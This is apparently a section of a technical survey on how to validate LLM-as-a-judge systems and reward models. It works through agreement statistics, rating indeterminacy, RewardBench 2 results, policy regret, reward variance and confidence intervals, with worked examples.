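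*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to data in which different people label different items. The procedure repeatedly draws a random sample of items and a fixed number of human labels for each, then replaces one of those labels with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement among the labels is not meaningfully lower after the swap. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, judges passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

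### Clear items and contested items

Both versions of the test give one verdict for a whole data set. *Beyond correlation* recommends splitting the items by how much people agreed on them. One of its examples is MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Five people judged whether the second sentence of each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and Claude 3 Sonnet answered the same question.

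| Items | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha, judge and majority | Raw agreement, judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

The judge gave a different answer on 11% of the items on which five people were unanimous, yet it looks as good as a person when Krippendorff's alpha is computed over all items. Its advantage came from the contested items, where people agree so little with one another that almost any third opinion compares well. In a simulation with two human labels per item, even random labels seemed to match people better than people matched each other when enough items were contested.

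The split exposes errors that an average hides, but the 1.00 in the table is an unfair standard because those items were selected for agreement between people. The right comparison is with a sixth person. Suppose everyone has a 90% chance of giving the usual answer on every item. Five people would be unanimous on 59% of the items, and a sixth would disagree with them on about 10% of those. Real items vary in difficulty, so a sixth person would probably disagree less often than that on the unanimous ones. The judge's 11% disagreement rate may therefore still be a fault, but a smaller one than the drop from 1.00 to 0.83 suggests.

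For matters of taste, *Beyond correlation* proposes comparing the whole spread of ratings. The researcher groups items by their median human rating $r$, or by the most common choice if the labels are preferences. Within each group, $P^h_r$ is the distribution of all the human ratings and $P^m_r$ the distribution of all the judge's ratings. With $|B_r|$ items in group $r$ and $n$ in total, the measure is

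$$JS_b = \sum_r \frac{|B_r|}{n}\,\text{JS}\big(P^h_r,\,P^m_r\big)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

This measure and the alternative annotator test give their best scores to different judges. Calderon and colleagues prove that when ratings are categories, the best possible judge in their test gives the majority vote on each item. In the 80% example, with enough raters for A to win every pair, that judge always answers A and has a divergence of 0.11. A judge that ignores the answers and picks A at random 80% of the time has a divergence of 0, although it agrees with people only 68% of the time. A judge can match the spread of opinion within a group without getting any particular item right, so *Beyond correlation* presents the divergence as a supplement to other measures.

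### When more than one rating is defensible

People may disagree because they make mistakes, have different tastes, or find several answers acceptable but have to choose one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that this last reason makes votes a poor standard for evaluating model judges.

When raters must each pick one label, no calculation on their votes can show how many would also have accepted the other. Suppose 40% of people call a comment toxic and 60% call it not toxic. If everyone is certain, 40% find "toxic" reasonable. If half of those who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", 70% do. A website that removes anything most people could reasonably call toxic should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

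Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option with a clear rule for using it. Otherwise, researchers can ask people and judges for a response set, meaning every label they find reasonable. If $y^H_k$ is the share of people who include label $k$, and $y^J_k$ is the share of the judge's runs that include it, the error on an item is

$$\sum_k \big(y^J_k - y^H_k\big)^2$$

and the researcher averages this over all items.

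The experiments covered 11 rating tasks and eight judges. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by agreement with single votes and Mistral Small ranked seventh. But Mistral Small was the best at matching people's filtering decisions, and Claude was 30% worse on that measure. The final conference version includes nine judges and reports 31% as the largest such gap.

The data behind these rankings contained only single votes, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed that a certain share of people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the analysis for a range of shares. They could measure this share directly for the judges, and it varied from 0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency of summaries, so judges clearly differ in how they resolve doubtful cases. The size of the effect on a real ranking depends on how people resolve such cases, which can only be measured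 by collecting response sets from people. Collecting them for a small part of the data may be enough, since in a simulation, a sample of 100 items with both single votes and response sets worked almost as well as full information.

The Jensen-Shannon measure from *Beyond correlation* does not solve this problem, because it also relies on single votes. When only single votes are available, Guerdan and colleagues prefer another comparison of distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human votes to the judge's. It was often the best of the measures based on votes.

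### Different verdicts on the same judge

A hypothetical toxicity judge shows how much the methods' results can differ. Of the 100 comments it labels, 50 are ones everyone agrees about, and the judge gets 5 of those wrong. On each of the other 50, 70% of people say "not toxic", and so does the judge.

| Method | Result for the judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people as the standard | 80%, against 79% between two people | As good as a person |
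| Alternative annotator test, three people, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\rho^f$ = 0.94, $\rho^h$ = 0.93 | Probably passes |
| Only the items on which people agree | Wrong on 10% | Makes clear mistakes |
| Response sets, with the website's rule | Right on 45 of 100 comments | Unusable |

The last row assumes that 40% of the people who said "not toxic" on a contested comment would also have accepted "toxic". Under that assumption, 58% of people find "toxic" reasonable, so the website should remove all 50 contested comments, but the judge lets all of them through.

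The verdicts differ because the methods make different assumptions. The first two treat the group's view as the target and individual departures from it as noise. Looking only at unanimous items assumes that a shared answer is the right one. With response sets, the user decides how to handle doubtful cases. A developer can choose between these assumptions only when they know how the judge will be used, which they don't if they publish it for general use.

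### Raw agreement, corrected agreement and correlation

*Beyond correlation* also lets us compare measures on the same judges, using preferences for the first two kinds and ratings for the last two. The preferences come from 52 MT-Bench comparisons between Alpaca, a weak chatbot, and GPT-3.5. In 79% of them, most people preferred GPT-3.5.

| Judge | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | Randolph's kappa | Chose GPT-3.5 |
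|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77% | 0.32 | 0.65 | 81% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 73% | 0.01 | 0.60 | 90% |

The two judges have nearly the same raw agreement, and neither beats a judge that always chooses GPT-3.5, which would score 79%. Alpha shows that GPT-4 had some ability to identify when Alpaca's answer was better, while Claude had almost none. Randolph's kappa assumes that a guesser picks each of the three verdicts equally often, so it only rescales raw agreement, and a judge can raise its score by favouring the usual winner. *Beyond correlation* describes Randolph's kappa as a better fit when one chatbot wins overwhelmingly and the researcher only wants to know which one. Alpha suits a researcher who needs to trust individual verdicts.

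A judge that agrees with people more often on single items can still give a worse estimate of the overall win rate. In 38 comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, people preferred GPT-4 in 53%. The GPT-4 judge agreed with them more often than the Claude judge did (61% to 50%), but it chose GPT-4 in 74% of the comparisons. The Claude judge chose GPT-4 in 45%, which is closer to the human figure.

The ratings are for the relevance of SummEval's summaries, and both the human ratings and the judges' ratings are medians. G-Eval is a method of prompting GPT-4 for ratings.

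| Judge | Krippendorff's alpha | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

G-Eval has the lowest alpha but nearly matches the best judge on both correlations. It ordered the summaries well but used the scale differently from people. The method of combining ratings also matters, since using means instead of medians raised the three Spearman values by 0.06 to 0.09.

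Different measures of agreement can also give very different values for the same ratings. The three human raters in *M-GATE* gave the same rating 51% of the time and were within one point of each other 79% of the time. Their alpha was 0.69 and their Pearson correlation was 0.71.

A gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement is also easy to misread, because it can appear even when no category dominates. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews ten studies with a median kappa of 0.78. It attributes the gap in another comparison, which had 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, to one category dominating, but those values imply a chance agreement of 51%, about what two equally common categories would produce.

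In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts checked annotations that were nearly all correct. They agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.067. The paper attributes the low kappa to the skewed labels and also reports a version of kappa that assumes the categories are equally common. It then cites the 95.7% agreement between the language model and the experts as evidence that the model performs at expert level. If each expert marked annotations correct at the same rate, however, the experts' agreement and kappa imply a rate of about 96%. A program that marked everything correct would therefore have agreed with them about as often as the model did.

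## Reward model benchmarks and what accuracy on preferences predicts

Developers use reward models to train language models on human preferences, but training with every candidate reward model to see which works best is expensive. Instead, they can compare candidates on benchmarks, which measure how often a reward model scores the better answer higher. This assumes that a more accurate reward model will also select better outputs or train a better language model. Experiments mostly support this assumption for selection but only partly for training.

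### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models learn from preference labels through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output gets a reward, and the probability that people prefer A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of $r_A - r_B$. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Early reward models for summarization used an equivalent formula.

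The formula assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. It allows cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, only by chance. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found cycles in fewer than 1% of small groups of items when a language model compared robot videos and answers about them. But the same model's 1-to-5 scores contradicted its preferences on about 20% of pairs, so turning ratings into preferences is risky.

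Training on preferences depends only on the differences between rewards for the same prompt, so a model can add a constant to all the rewards for one prompt without changing its training loss. That constant can ruin a correlation pooled across prompts. Suppose people rate two answers to one prompt 2 and 3, and two answers to another prompt 6 and 7. One reward model returns 0 and 1 for the first prompt and 4 and 5 for the second. Another returns 0 and 1 for the first prompt and −4 and −3 for the second. Both predict a 73% preference for the better answer to each prompt, so their training loss is the same. But the pooled Pearson correlation with the human ratings is 1 for the first model and −0.88 for the other. Tests of such models should therefore compare only answers to the same prompt.

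### Accuracy, log loss and calibration error

Accuracy on preference pairs is pairwise accuracy with people's choices as the standard, so it ignores the size of the difference in reward. Log loss takes the size into account:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(\text{chosen}_i \succ \text{rejected}_i)$$

Log loss is also the training objective. A model that gives every pair a probability of 50% has a log loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

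Calibration error measures whether the probabilities are honest. The researcher sorts the pairs into bins by the probability that the model gives its favoured answer, then compares the average probability in each bin with the model's accuracy there:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average probability}_b\big|$$

For example, models X and Y both score the answer people chose higher in 80 of 100 pairs. X always gives its higher-scored answer an 80% probability of being preferred, and Y gives it 99%. Model Z gives every answer the same reward and breaks ties at random.

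| Model | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Z | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |

Y has a worse log loss than Z because Y assigns probabilities near 0 or 1 even when it is wrong. Z is perfectly calibrated even though its predictions are uninformative, so calibration error should never be reported alone.

Y's reward differences are 3.3 times as large as X's, so dividing all of Y's rewards by 3.3 corrects the fault and makes it the same as X. The correction matters when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy, because multiplying the rewards by 3.3 has the same effect as dividing the penalty by 3.3. It doesn't change best-of-$N$ selection, which depends only on the order of the rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, lists calibration error among the measures for systems trained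 on human feedback, along with how often people prefer the trained model to a baseline.

### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first benchmark for reward models. It took its prompts from existing tests of language models and paired each with a chosen answer and a rejected one, so guessing gets 50%. Leading reward models soon scored around 90%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people typed into chatbots. In five of the domains, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three incorrect ones.

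| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers identified correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions (such as avoiding the letter "u") | 160 | A program checked the instruction |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote of models' answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written criteria, then a manual check |
| Focus (answering the question asked) | 495 | Incorrect answers came from altered prompts |
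| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote and checked the items |

The benchmark therefore tests agreement with a standard of correctness more than with people's preferences. Malik and colleagues chose this because preferences are subjective and may be a poor target for training.

A reward model gets credit for an item only if it scores the correct answer above the other three, so guessing gets 25%. Leading models score about 20 points lower here than on RewardBench. Having four answers instead of two explains only some of the drop. A model that knows 80% of the items and guesses the rest would get 90% with two answers and 85% with four.

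The ties domain has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score tests whether every correct answer gets a higher reward than every incorrect one. The rest tests whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scored correct ones. Rewards of 3 for "red", 2.5 for "green" and 1 for "brown" pass both tests. If "red" got 6 instead, the model would fail the second test, because the gap between "red" and "green" would be larger than the gap between "green" and "brown". A policy trained on those rewards would learn to say "red" more strongly than to avoid "brown".

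The test can also be used to evaluate LLM judges. Malik and colleagues tested each judge in two ways, having it pick the best of four answers or rate each answer from 1 to 10, and reported the higher score. Judges often gave several answers the same rating, so a correct answer that tied for first place earned partial credit.

| Scorer (2025 results) | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Ties | Math | Instructions | Average |
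|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit (72B, judge) | 96.8 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 80.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 86.2 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 76.5 |

Gemini was 12 points better than Skywork at math and 18 points worse at focus, large differences that the averages don't show. The averages also weight every domain equally, so one instruction prompt counts about three times as much as one focus prompt.

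### Selection works better than training

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to test whether the benchmark predicts how well a reward model performs best-of-$N$ selection. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Each reward model picked one answer per prompt, and the researchers scored the picks. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's benchmark average and the average score of its picks was 0.87.

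Two choices helped produce this high figure. The reward models varied widely in quality, which raises any correlation. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a fairly weak language model. Stronger ones got most of their 16 answers right, so it mattered little which answer a reward model picked.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

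| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu lineage, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

"Lineage" here means the model that the reward model was built from. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model but were trained differently afterward. "Familiar" means that the reward model's training data included the kind of prompts used in PPO.

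Over all 17 models, these scores give a Pearson correlation of 0.72 between RewardBench 2 and the result of PPO. Without the three models trained on flipped preferences, the correlation is −0.72. Those three models affect the correlation in the same way as outlier systems in translation contests. The nine models in the first row spanned 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them performed almost equally well. The three models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy.

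Those three were also the best at selecting among Tulu's answers. They could evidently recognise Tulu's better answers, so the problem must arise as training changes what the policy writes. Malik and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model or its relatives, which may contribute. With only three models in the group, the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, they sensibly advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to train one from their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the model.

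### Accuracy and policy regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the link between accuracy and results under more controlled conditions. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, Llama-3-instruct-8B, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model in turn served as the "golden" reward, a stand-in for people's true preferences, with the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs.

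The researchers then optimized a policy for each reward and measured how much of the possible gain the imperfect one had delivered. If $J$ is the average golden reward, $\pi_0$ the original policy, $\pi$ the policy optimized for the imperfect reward and $\pi^*$ the one optimized for the golden reward, the measure is

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

If optimizing the golden reward directly raises it by 2 points and optimizing the imperfect model raises it by 1.2, the ratio of the two gains is 0.6, and the 40% shortfall is the policy regret.

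Accuracy on RewardBench pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-$n$ selection and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. That seems to understate a correlation of 0.75, but reward models with similar accuracy did produce policies with quite different regret.

They compared accuracy with other measures on new sets of answers. The table shows each measure's Spearman correlation with the policy results.

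| Measure | Answers per prompt | Best-of-$n$ | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy | 5 | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall correlation | 5 | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Calibration error | 5 | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Calibration error predicted almost nothing about the results of best-of-$n$ or PPO. This is unsurprising for best-of-$n$, since models X and Y above would select the same answers. Wen and colleagues also ran PPO without a penalty for moving away from the original policy, so the scale of the rewards had less chance to matter than in ordinary training.

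Collecting more answers per prompt helped a little. Having more answers for fewer prompts was generally better when the total number of answers was fixed. But when the number of human comparisons was fixed, the advantage shrank quickly for best-of-$n$, and there was no clear advantage for PPO.

Accuracy best predicted best-of-$n$ results when it was measured on pairs of a middling answer and a poor one. It best predicted PPO results on pairs of a very good answer and a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy further towards high rewards. In best-of-$n$ selection on math prompts, accuracy on math had a correlation of 0.61 with the results, while accuracy on any other subject had at most 0.34. Under PPO, accuracy on math had a correlation of only 0.15 with results on math.

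A simple model shows what accuracy would predict if nothing else mattered. Suppose each reward is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. If $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and quality, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

and an increase of 1 in the reward brings an average increase of $\rho^2$ in true quality. (Wen and colleagues solve this relationship numerically, but the formula is exact.)

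| Accuracy | Correlation $\rho$ | Real share of a gain in reward, $\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

If a reward model's errors were independent noise, an accuracy of 75% would mean that only half of any gain in reward was real. Two reward models with equal accuracy would also always do equally well, but Wen and colleagues' models did not. With one golden reward, stronger selection hardly ever lowered the true reward, while with another it lowered the true reward for nearly every imperfect copy. The errors in the second case can't have been independent noise.

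No person judged the results of the experiment, and its ten reward models differed only in the noise in their labels. The reward models a developer chooses between also differ in lineage and training data, so accuracy may predict less for them.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy very slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to low reward variance, meaning that the rewards differ little across the policy's own outputs for a prompt.

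The simplest policy has one adjustable number, $\theta_y$, for each possible output $y$. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the output and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward, the effect of $\theta_y$ on the average reward is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

Training changes $\theta_y$ in proportion to this quantity. If all likely outputs have nearly the same reward, $r(y)-\bar r$ is close to 0 for each of them, so the policy hardly changes.

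Suppose a policy writes good and mediocre answers equally often, and gibberish once in a million times.

| | Good | Mediocre | Gibberish | Accuracy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model S | 1.00 | 0.98 | −1.00 | 3 of 3 pairs | 0.0001 |
| Reward model T | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 2 of 3 pairs | 1 |

Reward model T wrongly ranks gibberish above a mediocre answer, but it initially pushes the policy towards the good answer 100 times as strongly as S does. Scaling up S's rewards would not be a fair fix, because both models already use the whole range from −1 to 1. S uses nearly all of that range for a distinction the policy rarely needs.

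Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given gain in true reward is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. The proof covers ordinary language models but assumes very small training steps and exact gradients. For the simple policy above, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast if that model gives one excellent output a much higher reward than everything else. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) concludes more broadly from such cases that accuracy counts every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, although different errors affect training in different ways.

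To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B with several reward models. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, stood in for human preferences. They trained five reward models on pairs labeled by ArmoRM, varying how many pairs came from Pythia's own outputs ("on-policy") rather than a public dataset. A sixth ranked outputs exactly as ArmoRM did, but most of its rewards were closer together. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring variance.

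| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's outputs | Accuracy on the public collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The perfectly accurate model with squeezed scores raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one imperfect model even worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the gain from imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

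After one pass, variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on Pythia's outputs and −0.51 for accuracy on the public collection. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations appear to cover only six reward models, and the negative values are due in large part to the squeezed model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. Variance and accuracy on Pythia's outputs put the other five models in the same order, so the data can't show which matters more. Accuracy on the public collection puts those five in almost the reverse order. The experiment is therefore also good evidence for measuring accuracy on the policy's own outputs, although Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from doing so.

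High reward variance doesn't guarantee that training will improve the true reward either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gain in its own reward, but this did not carry over to the true reward. No reward model was best for all the language models, because variance depends on what a language model writes. In best-of-$N$ selection, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, whatever its variance.

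### A test with human judges

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the trained policies, which none of the experiments above did. They trained language models with different reward models and collected votes on the results from users of a large public platform. They then compared these votes with 12 measures of the reward models in 12 domains to find which measures best predicted success after training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines human preferences with pairs in which one answer is verifiably correct.

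The most direct way to validate a benchmark is to tie it to human votes on trained models, but the link may not hold for other policies. Malik and colleagues ran the human-preference part of one such benchmark on their own 17 reward models. Excluding the three trained on flipped preferences, its scores correlate at −0.29 with PPO results. This is less misleading than RewardBench 2's −0.72, but it doesn't help in choosing a reward model when lineages differ.

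### One ranking, two correlations

Correlations between a benchmark and later results also depend on the formula used to compute them, which a table in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) can illustrate. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs of answers to personal questions. Both answers in a pair are of good general quality, but only one meets the particular user's needs. The best reward model chose correctly at most 76% of the time in any domain.

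The researchers then used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and compared the models' ranking by results with their ranking on the benchmark. They report a normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) of 0.918 and a Spearman correlation of 0.257 for this comparison.

| Reward model | Rank on benchmark | Rank in selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 1 | 1 | 63 |
| Skywork 8B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
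| Skywork 1B | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Skywork 3B | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| InternLM2 20B | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 6 | 2 | 31 |

The squared rank differences add up to 9 + 1 + 16 = 26, so the Spearman correlation is $1 - 6\cdot 26/210 = 0.257$.

NDCG comes from research on search engines, where the first few results matter most. Each item has a gain that depends on its true rank. With six items, the gains are $2^6-1 = 63$ for the best, then 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. The formula divides the gain of the item in predicted place $i$ by a discount that grows down the list, and adds up the results:

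$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{\text{gain}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

The benchmark's order gives 86.8 and the true order gives 94.6. NDCG is the ratio, 0.918.

The best model alone contributes 63 of the 86.8 points. If it is ranked first, NDCG is at least 0.90, even when the other five are in reverse order and Spearman is −0.14. It is therefore more useful to compare 0.918 with the range from 0.90 to 1, which a random order would reach one time in six. The benchmark ranked the best model first but put the second best last.

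After PPO, the figures were 0.927 and 0.371, which support the same reading. Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by noting that each accuracy was measured on roughly 1,000 pairs, with a margin of error of about three points. The six accuracies are therefore fairly precise, but six models is still a small sample for judging how well a benchmark predicts anything.

### The margin of error on 195 pairs

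Accuracy itself needs an interval when the test is small. If a reward model is right on a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 language models partly by replacing human voters with a reward model that the company LM Arena had trained on over five million human preferences. The researchers first checked this model against human votes, excluding ties, and tested a public reward model on the same pairs. The paper gives no intervals, but they can be calculated with the formula.

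| Domain | Pairs | LM Arena's model | 95% interval | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 0.739 | 0.68–0.80 | 0.573 |
| Math | 120 | 0.875 | 0.82–0.93 | 0.708 |
| Specialist knowledge | 200 | 0.715 | 0.65–0.78 | 0.655 |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 0.742 | 0.70–0.79 | 0.596 |

The margin of error for coding is about six points either way. These data can't show whether LM Arena's model is better at coding than at specialist knowledge. Halving the margin would take four times as many pairs. If several pairs share a prompt, the true margin is wider than the formula gives.

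Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is easier, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference. On coding, LM Arena's model was right on 144 pairs and the public one on 112. They can have disagreed on at most 134 pairs, so the difference of 32 is at least $32/\sqrt{134}$, or 2.8, standard errors, and LM Arena's model is reliably better there. On specialist knowledge, the difference is 12 pairs and could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.5 standard errors. Publishing the number of pairs on which the two models disagreed would narrow that range to a single figure.

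On RewardBench 2, the same calculation gives the leading model's average score of 84.1 a margin of error of about two points, which is about the size of its lead over the next model.

Li and colleagues also show that a gap in accuracy between reward models can change a leaderboard. On everyday questions, where the reward model was the only source of evidence, replacing LM Arena's model with the public one changed the ranking of the 18 language models so much that its Spearman correlation with the original was 0.25. In the other three domains, where the method also used test questions with known answers, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.99.
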